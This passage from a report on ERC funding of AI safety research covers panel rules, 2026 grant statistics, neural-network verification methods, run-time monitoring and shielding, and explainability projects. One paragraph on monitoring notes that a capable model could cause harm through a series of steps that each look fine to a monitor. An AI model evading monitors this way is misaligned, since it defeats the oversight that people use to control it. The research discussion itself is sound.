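| How can a language model serve people with different preferences? | PE6 | Computer science |
| How can engineers keep a group of robots within safe limits? | PE7 | Systems engineering |
| What can a statistical method guarantee about a learning algorithm? | PE1 or PE6 | Mathematics or computer science |
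| What would make a company report faults in its own models? | SH1 or SH2 | Economics or law |
| How well can people judge a machine's explanation of its answer? | SH4 | Psychology and cognitive science |
| Whose values should an AI system follow? | SH5 | Philosophy |

A proposal that combines two of these questions still needs a main panel. For example, a project might first work out whose preferences a chatbot should follow and then design an algorithm to train it accordingly. The applicant could submit it to PE6 and name SH5, which covers philosophy, as the second panel. If both chairs agree, they can move it to SH5. PE6 can also ask SH5 members or outside experts to review it.

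The computer scientists in PE6 would still rank the project against other computer science. They can't fund the algorithm and drop the philosophy, because panels have to accept or reject a proposal as a whole. The original part is the connection between the two, so each half may look ordinary to specialists. A philosopher may recognise the theory of fair voting, and a computer scientist may recognise the training method. But reviewers who want ambitious projects may like the proposal because it combines them. The rules permit either outcome, so a lot depends on who is on the panel that year.

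A computer scientist and a philosopher could also apply together for a Synergy Grant. Applicants choose keywords instead of a panel, and the ERC forms groups of reviewers to match the proposals it receives, which suits a mixed project better. But the applicants have to show that the project goes beyond what each could achieve alone, and they face three rounds of evaluation instead of two. Few grants are available, but the odds are much better by the interview stage, because the applicants still in the running can together request at most three times the available budget.

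### Evidence from other research

There is very little direct evidence of how panels treat alignment. Reviewers must keep the evaluation confidential even after it ends. The ERC names panel members once a competition is over, but it can reject the proposal of anyone who contacts a reviewer. Applicants receive a report with the panel's comment and the individual reviews, but unsuccessful applicants seldom want to publish the reasons they were rejected.

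The most relevant research on what ERC panels select is about novelty. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan examined the publications of ERC applicants. They treated a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, such as a robotics journal and a journal of moral philosophy. They used novelty as a stand-in for risk because new combinations fail more often, but acknowledged that it captures only one kind of risk.

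Applicants with a history of novel research were less likely to win a grant than applicants without one. The difference was larger for early-career researchers, and it remained among applicants who had written some of the most highly cited papers in their fields. This is an uncomfortable finding for a funder that exists partly to support high-risk research, but it is consistent with the rules, because the questions reviewers must answer mention ambition but not risk.

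The finding is at most suggestive for alignment. Alignment researchers often combine fields that rarely cite each other, so the same tendency may hurt them. But the study measured applicants' earlier publications, and a person with a conventional record can propose an unconventional project. A lower success rate also does not show that reviewers disliked novelty, because applicants with unusual records may have written proposals that were weaker in other ways.

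Veugelers and colleagues also tested whether winning a grant makes researchers take more risks afterwards, as Leptin assumes in arguing for long grants. They found no significant effect among established researchers. Early-career winners did more novel work than applicants rejected at the interview stage, but partly because the rejected applicants became more cautious. These results give Leptin's assumption only limited support. The early-career result also hints that rejected applicants may learn to avoid risky topics, an effect that can't be seen by looking only at winners.

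The ERC identified 1,048 AI projects that it funded between 2007 and 2022, or about 65 a year, so its panels do not object to AI as a subject. This total does not show whether they are equally open to safety, and the titles of recent winning projects are a better guide to that.

### What PE6 funded in 2026

The 2026 Starting Grants are the latest round with a full list of winners. The European Research Council received a record 4,807 proposals, 22% more than the year before, and initially funded 421 of them (8.8%). The success rate in the previous round was 12.2%, according to *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026* by EU-Büro, a German advisory office for EU research funding.

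On 18 November the ERC (2026) published a list of 37 further winners. They probably come from the reserve list, which holds good proposals that the first budget couldn't cover. If none of the original winners has withdrawn, the ERC has now funded 458 proposals, a success rate of about 9.5%.

Mid-career researchers have had slightly better odds. The ERC funded 349 of 3,121 proposals (11.2%) for the 2025 Consolidator Grants, according to EU-Büro's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2025*. The 2026 round drew 3,060 proposals and has a budget of €673 million, according to *EUR 673 million is allocated to finance ERC Consolidator Grants 2026*. At the 2025 round's average grant size, that would pay for about 320 projects, or 10.5% of the proposals. The results are due in December 2026.

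The first list of winners in the physical sciences and engineering, which the ERC (2026) published on 3 September, has 22 projects from PE6. None has "alignment" in its title. The November list adds three PE6 projects, and one of these does: AlgoAlign, Ilija Bogunovic's project in Basel on "pluralistic" alignment of large language models, which means alignment with people who want different things. Sorted by title into the three grades of relevance, the 25 projects look like this:

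| Grade | PE6 projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1: alignment or AI safety as the stated aim | AlgoAlign | 1 |
| 2: a safety property of learning systems | REALM, CoGenT, AutoBayes, CODA | 4 |
| 3: general theory of learning systems | DELPHI, ErgCRL | 2 |
| Borderline | GDLNeuralArt, DataProvenance4GenAI | 2 |
| Not safety-relevant | All others | 16 |

Titles are a less reliable basis for grading than project summaries, and some of these grades could reasonably be different. REALM, on reliable reasoning in language models, and CODA, on certified decisions with AI systems, fairly clearly belong in grade 2. AutoBayes is about making AI reliable when it has little training data. CoGenT, on how language models compute and generalise, involves both interpretability and learning theory, so it goes into the grade nearer to safety.

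DELPHI concerns the foundations of a type of machine learning. ErgCRL concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and considers whether the average result over many attempts matches the result of one long attempt. A mismatch matters for safety because a strategy can have an excellent average result and still ruin most systems that use it.

The borderline projects address topics that safety researchers care about but don't name a safety property. GDLNeuralArt analyses the weights and internal representations of trained networks, which could help with interpretability. DataProvenance4GenAI is about where the data behind generative AI comes from. The PE6 project POLARIS doesn't count, despite having "trusted" in its title, because it is about automated reasoning and doesn't mention learning systems.

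By this count, seven of the 25 projects (28%) are safety-relevant, or nine if the borderline cases are included. That is a substantial share for a panel that also has to fund cryptography, computer networks, graphics and quantum computing. The list gives little reason to think PE6 is hostile to research on reliable AI.

The result for alignment in the narrow sense is much weaker, with one project out of 25. Panels may have rejected other alignment proposals, or few researchers may have submitted any. Applicants may also avoid the word "alignment". A researcher working on reliable reasoning in language models could call much the same project alignment when applying to the AI Security Institute and reliability when applying to PE6, where more of the reviewers would recognise the problem.

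Two of the three November winners in PE6, AlgoAlign and CODA, were safety-relevant, compared with five of the first 22. If the November winners came from the reserve list, the panel thought both projects good enough to fund but ranked them below those on the first list. Chance could easily explain the higher share of safety-relevant projects among the November winners, even if the panel doesn't rank safety lower. If seven safety-relevant projects were scattered at random among 25 places, at least two would land in the bottom three about 18% of the time.

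Counting only projects funded by PE6, the computer science panel, understates the safety-relevant work the ERC funds. SH2, the law and politics panel, funded ALIGNING-AI, a project on the politics of alignment, according to the ERC (2026) list for the social sciences and humanities. PE7 funded SPAROTICS, Lars Lindemann's project in Zurich on the robustness of time-critical systems, with applications to groups of autonomous machines. The earth science panel also has a relevant project, RAPTURE, which aims to make AI projections trustworthy for unprecedented rainfall extremes, a problem of robustness under changed conditions.

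### How the money follows the proposals

The ERC divides the money for each Starting, Consolidator or Advanced Grant round among its panels in proportion to the funding their applicants request. If many more computer scientists apply, their panel, PE6, gets a larger share.

This gives researchers some collective influence over the budget. At the 2026 success rate, 20 additional alignment proposals of average cost would bring PE6 enough money for about two more grants. But the panel could spend that money on anything in computer science, so alignment might get none of it. In a directed call, the funder reserves the money for the topic.

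Under the same rule, success rates should be similar across panels, so the number of proposals PE6 received can be estimated from its 25 winners. At a success rate of about 9.5%, it received around 260. If the panel interviewed 44 applicants, the maximum under the 2027 rules, about one in six passed the first step, and more than half of those interviewed won. Most rejections would then have been based on five pages and a CV. If reviewers do misjudge alignment, the mistake would do the most damage at the first step, because applicants rejected there never get to reply.

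### What a run of rejections would prove

If 20 alignment researchers applied for Starting Grants and all of them failed, that would not by itself show that the panel is biased. With a success rate of p, the chance that n average proposals all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, if the decisions are independent. At the 8.8% success rate in the September results, this gives 0.912²⁰, or about 16%, even if the panel treats alignment exactly like every other topic.

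Statisticians commonly doubt chance as an explanation when it would produce the result less than 5% of the time. Reaching that threshold would take 33 straight failures, since the number of failures must exceed ln(0.05)/ln(0.912), or about 32.5. With the November winners included, the chance of 20 straight failures drops to about 13%, and 30 would be enough.

If biased reviewers halved each alignment proposal's chance of success, from 8.8% to 4.4%, all 20 would fail about 41% of the time. Twenty failures are therefore only about two and a half times as likely under a panel this biased as under a fair one. Someone who started out thinking the panels were probably fair should become less sure, but shouldn't change their mind completely.

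The calculation assumes that alignment proposals are as good as the rest. A fair panel would reject more of them if they are weaker, perhaps because the field is young and its applicants have less experience of the ERC. If they are stronger, a run of rejections would be more suspicious than the calculation shows. The decisions are also not fully independent, because the same reviewers judge all the proposals in a panel, so one influential sceptic could affect every alignment proposal that year.

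PE6 funded one project with alignment in its title. Whether that is too few depends on how many such proposals it received. At a 9.5% success rate, ten or eleven proposals should produce about one grant. If there were 50, a fair panel would fund one or none of them only about 4% of the time, and the suspicion of bias would be justified. Without the number of proposals, one grant is compatible with a panel that favours alignment proposals, treats them fairly or is biased against them.

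Even with that number, one year's data would be too little to detect a moderate bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a panel had halved the success rate of alignment proposals, a researcher would need about 200 of them. PE6 received only around 260 Starting Grant proposals in 2026 across all of computer science.

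## ERC grants on verification and robustness

The ERC has funded verification research since before neural networks came to dominate AI, which is long enough to check whether work on topics that researchers chose themselves carries over to advanced systems. Researchers can prove properties of neural networks that testing cannot establish. But most of the networks they have proved results about are far smaller than the models behind chatbots, and it isn't obvious that the results mean much for those models.

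### Local robustness

An image classifier receives a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes a score fⱼ(x) for each possible class j. It then picks the class with the highest score. Suppose an image x₀ shows a stop sign, and c is the class "stop sign". The classifier is *locally robust* at x₀ for a distance ε if

f_c(x) > fⱼ(x) for every class j ≠ c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

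A classifier is robust at x₀ if its predicted class stays the same for every input within distance ε of x₀. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single number in the input, so ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 at the same time. The classifier is robust if the decision margin, which is the right class's lead over its closest rival, stays positive throughout this region.

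Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call local robustness the most widely studied property in the field. It is easy to write down, but a proof covers only one image and its near neighbours, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover the next photograph of the same sign.

### Bounds, exact search and monitoring

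A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. In much of this research the function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A network with two inputs and two such units is small enough to verify by hand:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
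- decision margin = 2h₁ − h₂

At the input (1, 0), both units equal 1 and the margin is 1, so the network picks the right class. The task is to find how far the two inputs can change before the network picks the wrong class.

The cheapest method is *interval bound propagation*, which pushes ranges of numbers through the network one layer at a time. For ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The calculation goes like this:

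1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and at most 1.2. The sum x₁ + x₂ has the same range.
2. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. The margin is therefore at least 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4.

Since 0.4 is positive, the network is robust at ε = 0.1. For any ε up to 0.5, the same steps give a lower bound of 2(1 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) = 1 − 6ε. At ε = 0.2 this is −0.2, so the method fails to prove robustness.

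The network is nevertheless robust at ε = 0.2. The interval calculation combines the lowest possible h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.8, with the highest possible h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.2, and no single input can meet both requirements. An exact calculation accounts for this. Both units stay positive throughout the region, so the margin is 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − 3x₂. Its smallest value is 1 − 4ε, at the corner where x₁ = 1 − ε and x₂ = ε.

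| ε | Interval lower bound (1 − 6ε) | True smallest margin (1 − 4ε) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Robust, and interval bounds prove it |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Robust, but interval bounds cannot prove it |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | Not robust |

At ε = 0.3 the input (0.7, 0.3) is a genuine counterexample, with h₁ = 0.4, h₂ = 1 and a margin of −0.2.

Interval bounds never certify a network that isn't robust, but a network they fail to certify may still be robust. They also get looser quickly as networks get deeper, because each layer adds its own overestimate to the previous layer's. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some tighter bounds with interval bounds to save memory, the final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

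Tighter methods such as CROWN carry linear formulas in the original inputs through the network, instead of ranges. In the small example this gives the exact answer, since both units stay positive. A unit whose input z could be positive or negative still causes some error. For example, if z may lie between −1 and 3, CROWN bounds ReLU(z) from above by the line 0.75(z + 1), which gives 0.75 at z = 0, where the true value is 0.

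An *exact solver* removes the remaining error by considering cases. It looks for a counterexample, an input in the region with a margin of zero or less. Each ReLU unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. Once the solver fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and linear programming can find a counterexample or show that none exists for that combination of states. If no combination has one, the network is robust.

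With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, which is too many to check one by one. Solvers therefore use *branch and bound*, splitting the problem into pieces and discarding every piece that a quickly computed bound can settle. In the small example at ε = 0.2, a solver could cut the range of x₁ in half. Interval bounds then guarantee a margin of at least 0.2 for the upper half, which settles it, but only 0 for the lower half, which is not quite enough. Cutting the lower half again gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.2, which completes the proof.

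Real problems must be split into far more pieces. After ten rounds of splitting, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had nearly 50,000 subproblems for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network's weights took up 1.5 megabytes, and the solver's variables about 1.5 gigabytes. Better engineering helps with memory, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

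*Run-time monitoring* avoids this problem by checking the system as it runs instead of proving anything in advance. An engineer states a property, such as "the robot never enters the marked area". A separate program checks each new event against the property and raises an alarm when the system breaks it or comes close. The monitor doesn't need to analyse the network, so the network can be any size. But it can only check what has happened so far, and an alarm is useful only if somebody still has time to act on it.

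A monitor cannot detect violations of some requirements. A single event can show that the robot entered the marked area, but no finite record can show that it will never return to its charger, since it might do so tomorrow. Computer scientists call the requirement to stay out of the area a safety property and the requirement to eventually return to the charger a liveness property.

### The grants

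ERC projects have worked on all of these methods. The main ones are:

| Project | Principal investigator and host | Grant | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIWARE | Marta Kwiatkowska, Oxford | Advanced, 2009 call | Verify software in everyday objects |
| FUN2MODEL | Marta Kwiatkowska, Oxford | Advanced, 2018 call | Guarantee safety, robustness and fairness of decisions based on machine learning |
| VAMOS | Thomas Henzinger, Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) | Advanced, from 2022 | Monitor software while it runs |
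| DEUCE | Nils Jansen, Bochum | Starting, 2022 call | Verify systems that learn by trial and error |
| VeriDeL | Guy Katz, Jerusalem | Starting, 2023 call | Verify much larger neural networks |
| CONCISE | Maryam Kamgarpour, Lausanne | Consolidator, 2025 call | Keep interacting machines within safety limits |

Kwiatkowska moved into neural networks from the verification of ordinary software. The VERIWARE proposal was about "everyware", its term for sensors and small computers in everyday objects that people rely on for things like banking and healthcare. CORDIS lists machine learning among the techniques that would be used to verify these systems while they were running. FUN2MODEL, nine years later, was about verifying learning systems themselves.

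This is the kind of career that Leptin has in mind when she asks funders to support people and not only topics. Kwiatkowska proposed verifying neural networks and the panel agreed, so the ERC didn't have to identify the need itself. One successful career doesn't show how often this happens, though, and many verification researchers presumably stayed with ordinary software.

The University of Oxford announced that Marta Kwiatkowska had been awarded a five-year, €2.4 million ERC Advanced Grant for the FUN2MODEL project (*Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced*). The project ran for six years, from October 2019 to September 2025, according to the university's *From FUNction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*. Kwiatkowska argued that existing work on robustness dealt only with simple properties and with perception, such as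 recognising images. An autonomous agent also has to make plans, act on incomplete information and deal with other agents, and the project aimed to provide guarantees for those abilities too.

The results up to March 2024 listed on CORDIS include a method that starts from a set of acceptable outputs and works backwards to a region of inputs that are certain to produce them. This allows *quantitative* verification, in which the answer is a proportion instead of a yes or no. For the small network above, an exact solver shows only that the network is not robust at ε = 0.3. A quantitative answer would be that it picks the right class for about 98% of the inputs in the ε = 0.3 region. This is much more informative if disturbances are random, but less reassuring if an attacker can choose the input, because the attacker will look for the other 2%.

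Kwiatkowska's team also developed guarantees for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions rather than fixed values, and applied robustness methods to language processing. In learning theory, they studied when an efficient algorithm can learn a rule that withstands an attacker who alters the inputs. Their results for binary inputs depend on assumptions about the data's distribution and limits on the attacker's power.

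FUN2MODEL also studied systems of several agents. The team extended PRISM-games, a program that checks properties of games that involve chance, to find strategies from which no player gains by deviating. It can choose among these by total benefit or by fairness. The team later added agents that perceive the world through neural networks and see only part of it. They also had people play a trust game against a bot whose decisions came from a model of human reasoning. Guarantees about interacting agents could well become more important as companies deploy AI systems in groups, although a proof about a game with known rules and payoffs is still far from one about a few hundred language models sharing a computer network.

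Henzinger's VAMOS project has €2,451,281 in funding and runs until the end of December 2026, according to ISTA's *Vigilant Algorithmic Monitoring of Software*. Its premise is that computers now have spare hardware, some of which could monitor the software running on the rest. ISTA lists 96 publications from the project, which is a lot even for an Advanced Grant.

Henzinger's team extended safety and liveness from yes-or-no properties to quantities such as cost or distance from failure. They proved that every such property is the minimum of a safety part and a liveness part. They also identified a class of properties that a monitor can track to any desired precision with finite memory. This matters in practice because a monitor that has to store everything will eventually run out of space.

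The most direct application to AI is a monitor for bias. After each decision a system makes, the monitor updates its estimate of how unfair the system has been and gives an error bound and a confidence level. As a simplified example, suppose a bank's program has decided 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, approving 60% in one group and 45% in the other. If the decisions are independent, Hoeffding's inequality puts both true approval rates within 4.7 percentage points of the observed ones, with 95% confidence. The true gap is then between about 5.6 and 24.4 points, so the bank can be fairly sure that there is one. The VAMOS monitors handle a harder case in which each event may depend on the one before.

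The team has also built prototype software for connecting monitors to other programs. According to CORDIS, it works when the monitor has access only to a program's inputs and outputs, and when the monitor has to skip some events to keep up. Both conditions are realistic for an outsider trying to check a company's AI system. The project also includes work beyond monitoring. In *Learning control policies for stochastic systems with reach-avoid guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee worked on controllers with a guarantee of reaching a goal while avoiding danger.

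**Katz** has worked on exact verification of neural networks since the field's early days. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, and proved that verifying these networks is NP-complete. They tested the solver on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Katz received the Starting Grant in 2023, according to the Young Academy of Europe.

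According to Katz's proposal, as quoted by CORDIS, verification "only scales to medium-sized" networks, while real-world systems are much larger. VeriDeL is supposed to produce methods for networks "orders of magnitude larger than is possible today". One approach is to rule out large parts of the search early. Another is abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one built so that if it satisfies the property, the original must too. If the smaller network doesn't satisfy it, the solver puts some of the missing detail back and tries again.

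CORDIS's *Verifiably Safe and Correct Deep Neural Networks* lists 14 papers from the project. They include *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which presents a general-purpose verifier, and a paper on a method for certifying a classifier's outputs in aerospace. Five are about explaining what models do, for example how hard it is to compute certain kinds of explanation. Explanation was not among the proposal's three main objectives, so Katz seems to have used the freedom to change direction that supporters of ERC grants value. None of the titles mentions very large networks, which is weak evidence that scaling up has been harder than finding other uses for the same tools, though the project is still under way.

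Two papers by Katz and colleagues address bugs in the verifiers themselves. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three of the seven ranked tools gave incorrect answers or failed to back up a counterexample. One tool did so 55 times, though its method doesn't guarantee correct answers. The organisers also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. Katz and colleagues want verifiers to output a proof that a small, separate and trusted program can check. Kaulen and colleagues cite one of the two papers when they name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, so this part of VeriDeL has already influenced the field's thinking about its standards.

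**Jansen** and **Kamgarpour** work on systems that act over time. Jansen's grant, DEUCE, is worth €1.5 million, according to Ruhr University Bochum, and GSI's *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty* gives its dates as 2023 to 2027. It is about reinforcement learning, in which a system may have to do something dangerous to learn that it is dangerous. CORDIS gives three reasons why verification has not solved this problem. Realistic environments have too many states to check one by one, they are usually continuous, while the standard methods are designed for separate steps, and nobody knows exactly how they behave. Jansen wants to learn simplified models that keep only what matters for safety, and to make the guarantees hold even if those models are somewhat wrong.

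PE7, the systems engineering panel, recently funded Kamgarpour's CONCISE, which is too new to have results. The project concerns machines whose safety depends on each other's actions, such as self-driving cars at a junction or suppliers on a power grid. According to CORDIS, existing learning algorithms can handle complicated interactions but lack proven guarantees for real systems with safety constraints. The European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2025) shows that in the same round PE7 also funded ARGON, Sergio Grammatico's project in Delft on game-theoretic control under constraints.

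### Do the proofs carry over to large language models?

The obvious objection to this research is that proofs about small networks may be of no use for large language models. The annual verification competition gives a good idea of the sizes involved. These are some of its 2025 test problems, as Kaulen and colleagues list them:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
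| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

A benchmark's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that anyone solved it. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. But VGGNet16 was not in that track, and some of the questions about it involve changes to a single pixel. Parameter counts can also be misleading. The image generators are large, but only five of their input values vary, which makes the set of inputs much easier to search.

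The 2026 results are similar. Vorobyov and Ilyushin proved a property of an image classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights, or at most 24 million parameters at four bytes each. They also computed bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had a single hidden layer and they built it to measure memory use.

The transformer row is the most relevant because language models have the same basic design. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, so that verifiers could handle them. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as these transformers.

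Faster solvers would narrow this gap, and the field has made progress. Some of the original ACAS Xu questions took days, while the competition now allows 116 seconds for each. But a solver that could handle GPT-3 would still need a property to prove, and this seems the more serious obstacle. Words can't change by a small amount ε the way pixels can. Replacing "now" with "not" changes one letter and reverses the meaning of many sentences, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. The properties people most want from a chatbot, such as honesty, have no agreed mathematical definition. Even a proof of local robustness wouldn't help much, because a model that gives the same dishonest answer to every version of a question is robust.

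*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) confirms that work on verifying language models still relies mainly on probing and testing. The paper offers a possible way forward by relating transformers to weighted automata, simple machines that read a text symbol by symbol and assign it a number, such as a probability. This lets researchers use tools from an older branch of computer science, such as a statistical test of whether two models produce the same distribution of outputs, within some tolerance. A developer might use such a test to check that a compressed model still behaves like the original, though it wouldn't show that the original was safe.

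An earlier FUN2MODEL paper covers the same kind of machine. In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Language Tasks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks, the type of language model that transformers largely replaced. The idea was still relevant to transformers. Defenders of free choice hope for this sort of carry-over, though in this case it involved an idea rather than a guarantee.

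One reply to the scaling objection is that small networks matter too. The competition includes networks from Collins Aerospace that predict when an aircraft part will wear out, and they have at most 262,000 parameters. A proof about such a system is valuable even if verification never scales to chatbots. This is a good defence of the grants as engineering research, but it doesn't answer people who want more alignment research because they fear losing control over much more capable systems.

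Monitoring is a stronger reply because it doesn't depend on the size of the model. A VAMOS-style monitor could sit between a language model and the outside world and check every action the model tries to take. For example, it could stop an AI agent from deleting files outside its own folder, or measure whether a hiring assistant favours men. But somebody still has to define precisely what counts as a violation, and a rule like "never mislead the user" is harder to check than "never delete these files". A capable model might also do harm through a series of steps that each look fine.

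Shielding replaces a dangerous action with a safe one before it happens. A shield needs a model of the environment to tell which actions are dangerous, and DEUCE's work on uncertain models could help with this. Checking every action can be slow, so a designer may use verification to find the situations in which the system could go wrong, and run the shield only there. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a VeriDeL publication by Corsi, Katz and colleagues, covers this combination of verification and shielding. Shields suit robots well because engineers can describe a collision in terms of positions and speeds. It is much harder to say in advance which sentences would be dangerous for a chatbot to write.

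A related idea is to verify a small filter that screens the input to a large model. The competition's safeNLP problems involve such filters. One network recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another deals with medical queries. Each has only about 4,000 parameters, so current tools can verify them. But the filter's input is a list of 30 numbers that a much larger language model produces from the sentence, and the proof covers only a box around the numbers for known sentences and their variations. If a user phrases the question in an unexpected way, the numbers may fall outside the box, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

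Katz is now also working more directly on generative AI, leading the Hebrew University's part of RobustifAI. This consortium has €9.3 million from Horizon Europe for three years from June 2025, according to the British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Hebrew University Joins RobustifAI*. In this case, the expertise has carried over to newer systems with the help of funding from outside the ERC.

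The last reply is to verify the ordinary software around the model. An AI agent works through programs that control which files it can open and which websites it can reach. If those programs are correct, the limits hold however capable the model is. Proving software correct has traditionally taken a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Ordinary code is much easier to verify than a neural network, because every instruction has a defined meaning and properties such as "this program never crashes with a memory error" are precise. A language model's weights have no such meaning, and its intended behaviour is seldom so precise. A proof about the software around a model can make that software a trustworthy container, but it establishes nothing about the model. Even a trustworthy container can't stop a model from persuading a person to do something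 harmful.

The ERC also funds a good deal of research on ordinary verification. The computer science panel's 2025 Consolidator Grants include Yakir Vizel's StrongMC, on automatically checking whether systems meet their specifications; Rayna Dimitrova's SyReP, on generating programs from a description of what they should do; and Marco Guarnieri's Primula, on preventing processors from leaking secrets. None of these counts as safety-relevant machine learning under the rule used here, because their titles don't concern a property of a learning system. They may still do more to help contain AI agents than further proofs about image classifiers would.

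## ERC grants on interpretability, language models and learning theory

Verification needs a precise property, and nobody can yet state one for most of what people want from a language model. Other ERC projects address more basic questions: how to explain a system's decisions to the people affected, what happens inside a language model, and what guarantees are possible for a system that learns from data.

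| Project | Principal investigator and host | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Fosca Giannotti, Pisa | Advanced, 2019 | Explaining the decisions of opaque systems |
| ADIX | Francesca Toni, Imperial College London | Advanced, 2020 call | Explanations that people can question |
| Control-LM | Yonatan Belinkov, Technion, Haifa | Starting, 2024 call | Mechanisms inside language models |
| COMFORMAL | Christos Tzamos, Athena Research Center, Greece | Consolidator, 2025 call | Computational foundations of reliable learning |
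| AUQuant | Gergely Neu, Pompeu Fabra, Barcelona | Consolidator, 2025 call | Uncertainty in learning and decisions |
| TOURMALET | Francis Bach, INRIA, France | Advanced, 2025 call | Graphical models, actions and calibration |
| REALM | Michael Hahn, Saarland | Starting, 2026 call | Reliable reasoning in language models |
| CoGenT | Ryan Cotterell, ETH Zurich | Starting, 2026 call | Computation and generalisation in language models |
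| GDLNeuralArt | Haggai Maron, Technion, Haifa | Starting, 2026 call | Learning from the weights of trained networks |
| AutoBayes | Vincent Fortuin, Nuremberg | Starting, 2026 call | Reliable AI with little data |

The computer science panel, PE6, chose the last seven, according to lists of winners such as the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2026). These projects are so new that they are still mostly plans.

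### Explaining single decisions

Giannotti's XAI project received €2.5 million for five years, according to the KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*. The project's core method is LORE, short for "local rule-based explainer". *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE on the assumption that the boundary between a system's yes and no decisions is usually simple near any one case, though it may be very complicated overall.

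Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to someone who earns €24,000 a year and owes €9,000. LORE explains the refusal in four steps:

1. It generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one. A genetic algorithm mixes and alters their features over several rounds, and looks for cases close to the line between refusal and approval.
2. It runs the bank's program on all of them and records the decisions.
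3. It trains a small decision tree to reproduce those decisions.
4. It follows the real applicant's path through the tree to get a rule, then looks for nearby paths that end in approval.

The rule might be "refuse if income is below €28,000 and debt is above €5,000". The nearby paths give *counterfactuals*, changes that would have reversed the decision, such as cutting the debt to €5,000. LORE only needs to query the program, so an outsider could use it without seeing the code.

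Researchers test how faithful the explanation is by counting how often the tree and the program agree. If the two agree on 960 of 1,000 artificial applicants, the tree's fidelity is 96%. Giannotti and Guidotti (2019) reported that the method mimicked black-box systems more accurately than existing approaches.

High fidelity doesn't prove that the tree uses the same factors as the program. Suppose the program decides by postcode, and nearly all the artificial applicants with low incomes also have postcodes it rejects. A rule about income will then match its decisions almost perfectly, but a rejected applicant who gets a pay rise will still be refused a loan. LORE also generates different artificial applicants on each run, so two runs may give different explanations for the same refusal. A later version reduces this problem by generating several sets of applicants and merging the resulting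 trees.

The project's last periodic report, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, covers the period up to September 2025 and lists about 150 publications, 14 doctoral theses, and versions of the method for images, time series and medical records. The team also tested explanations on more than 200 health professionals with a "judge-advisor" design, in which people typically make a judgement, see the system's advice and may then change their minds. This measures whether people trust the advice, but a good explanation should also make them trust the advice less when it is wrong, which is harder to test.

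Giannotti also planned to work on causal explanations, according to CORDIS. These could help with the postcode problem, but the report presents four kinds of explanation as the main results and describes none of them as causal.

Brogan's *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible for health* also puts Toni's ADIX at €2.5 million. Toni wants the project to go further by letting people question an explanation and having the AI system improve in response. CORDIS's *A radical re-thinking of explainable AI* criticises most existing explanations as "shallow, static". ADIX uses computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a debate as a graph in which arguments support or attack each other.

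Toni's method SpArX turns a neural network into such a graph. It first merges units that behave alike. Each remaining unit then becomes an argument, each positive weight becomes a support and each negative weight becomes an attack. An argument's strength is its unit's output.

In the loan example, the argument for approval might have one supporter of strength a, to do with steady income, and one attacker of strength b, to do with debt. Its own strength could be

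σ(2a − 3b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

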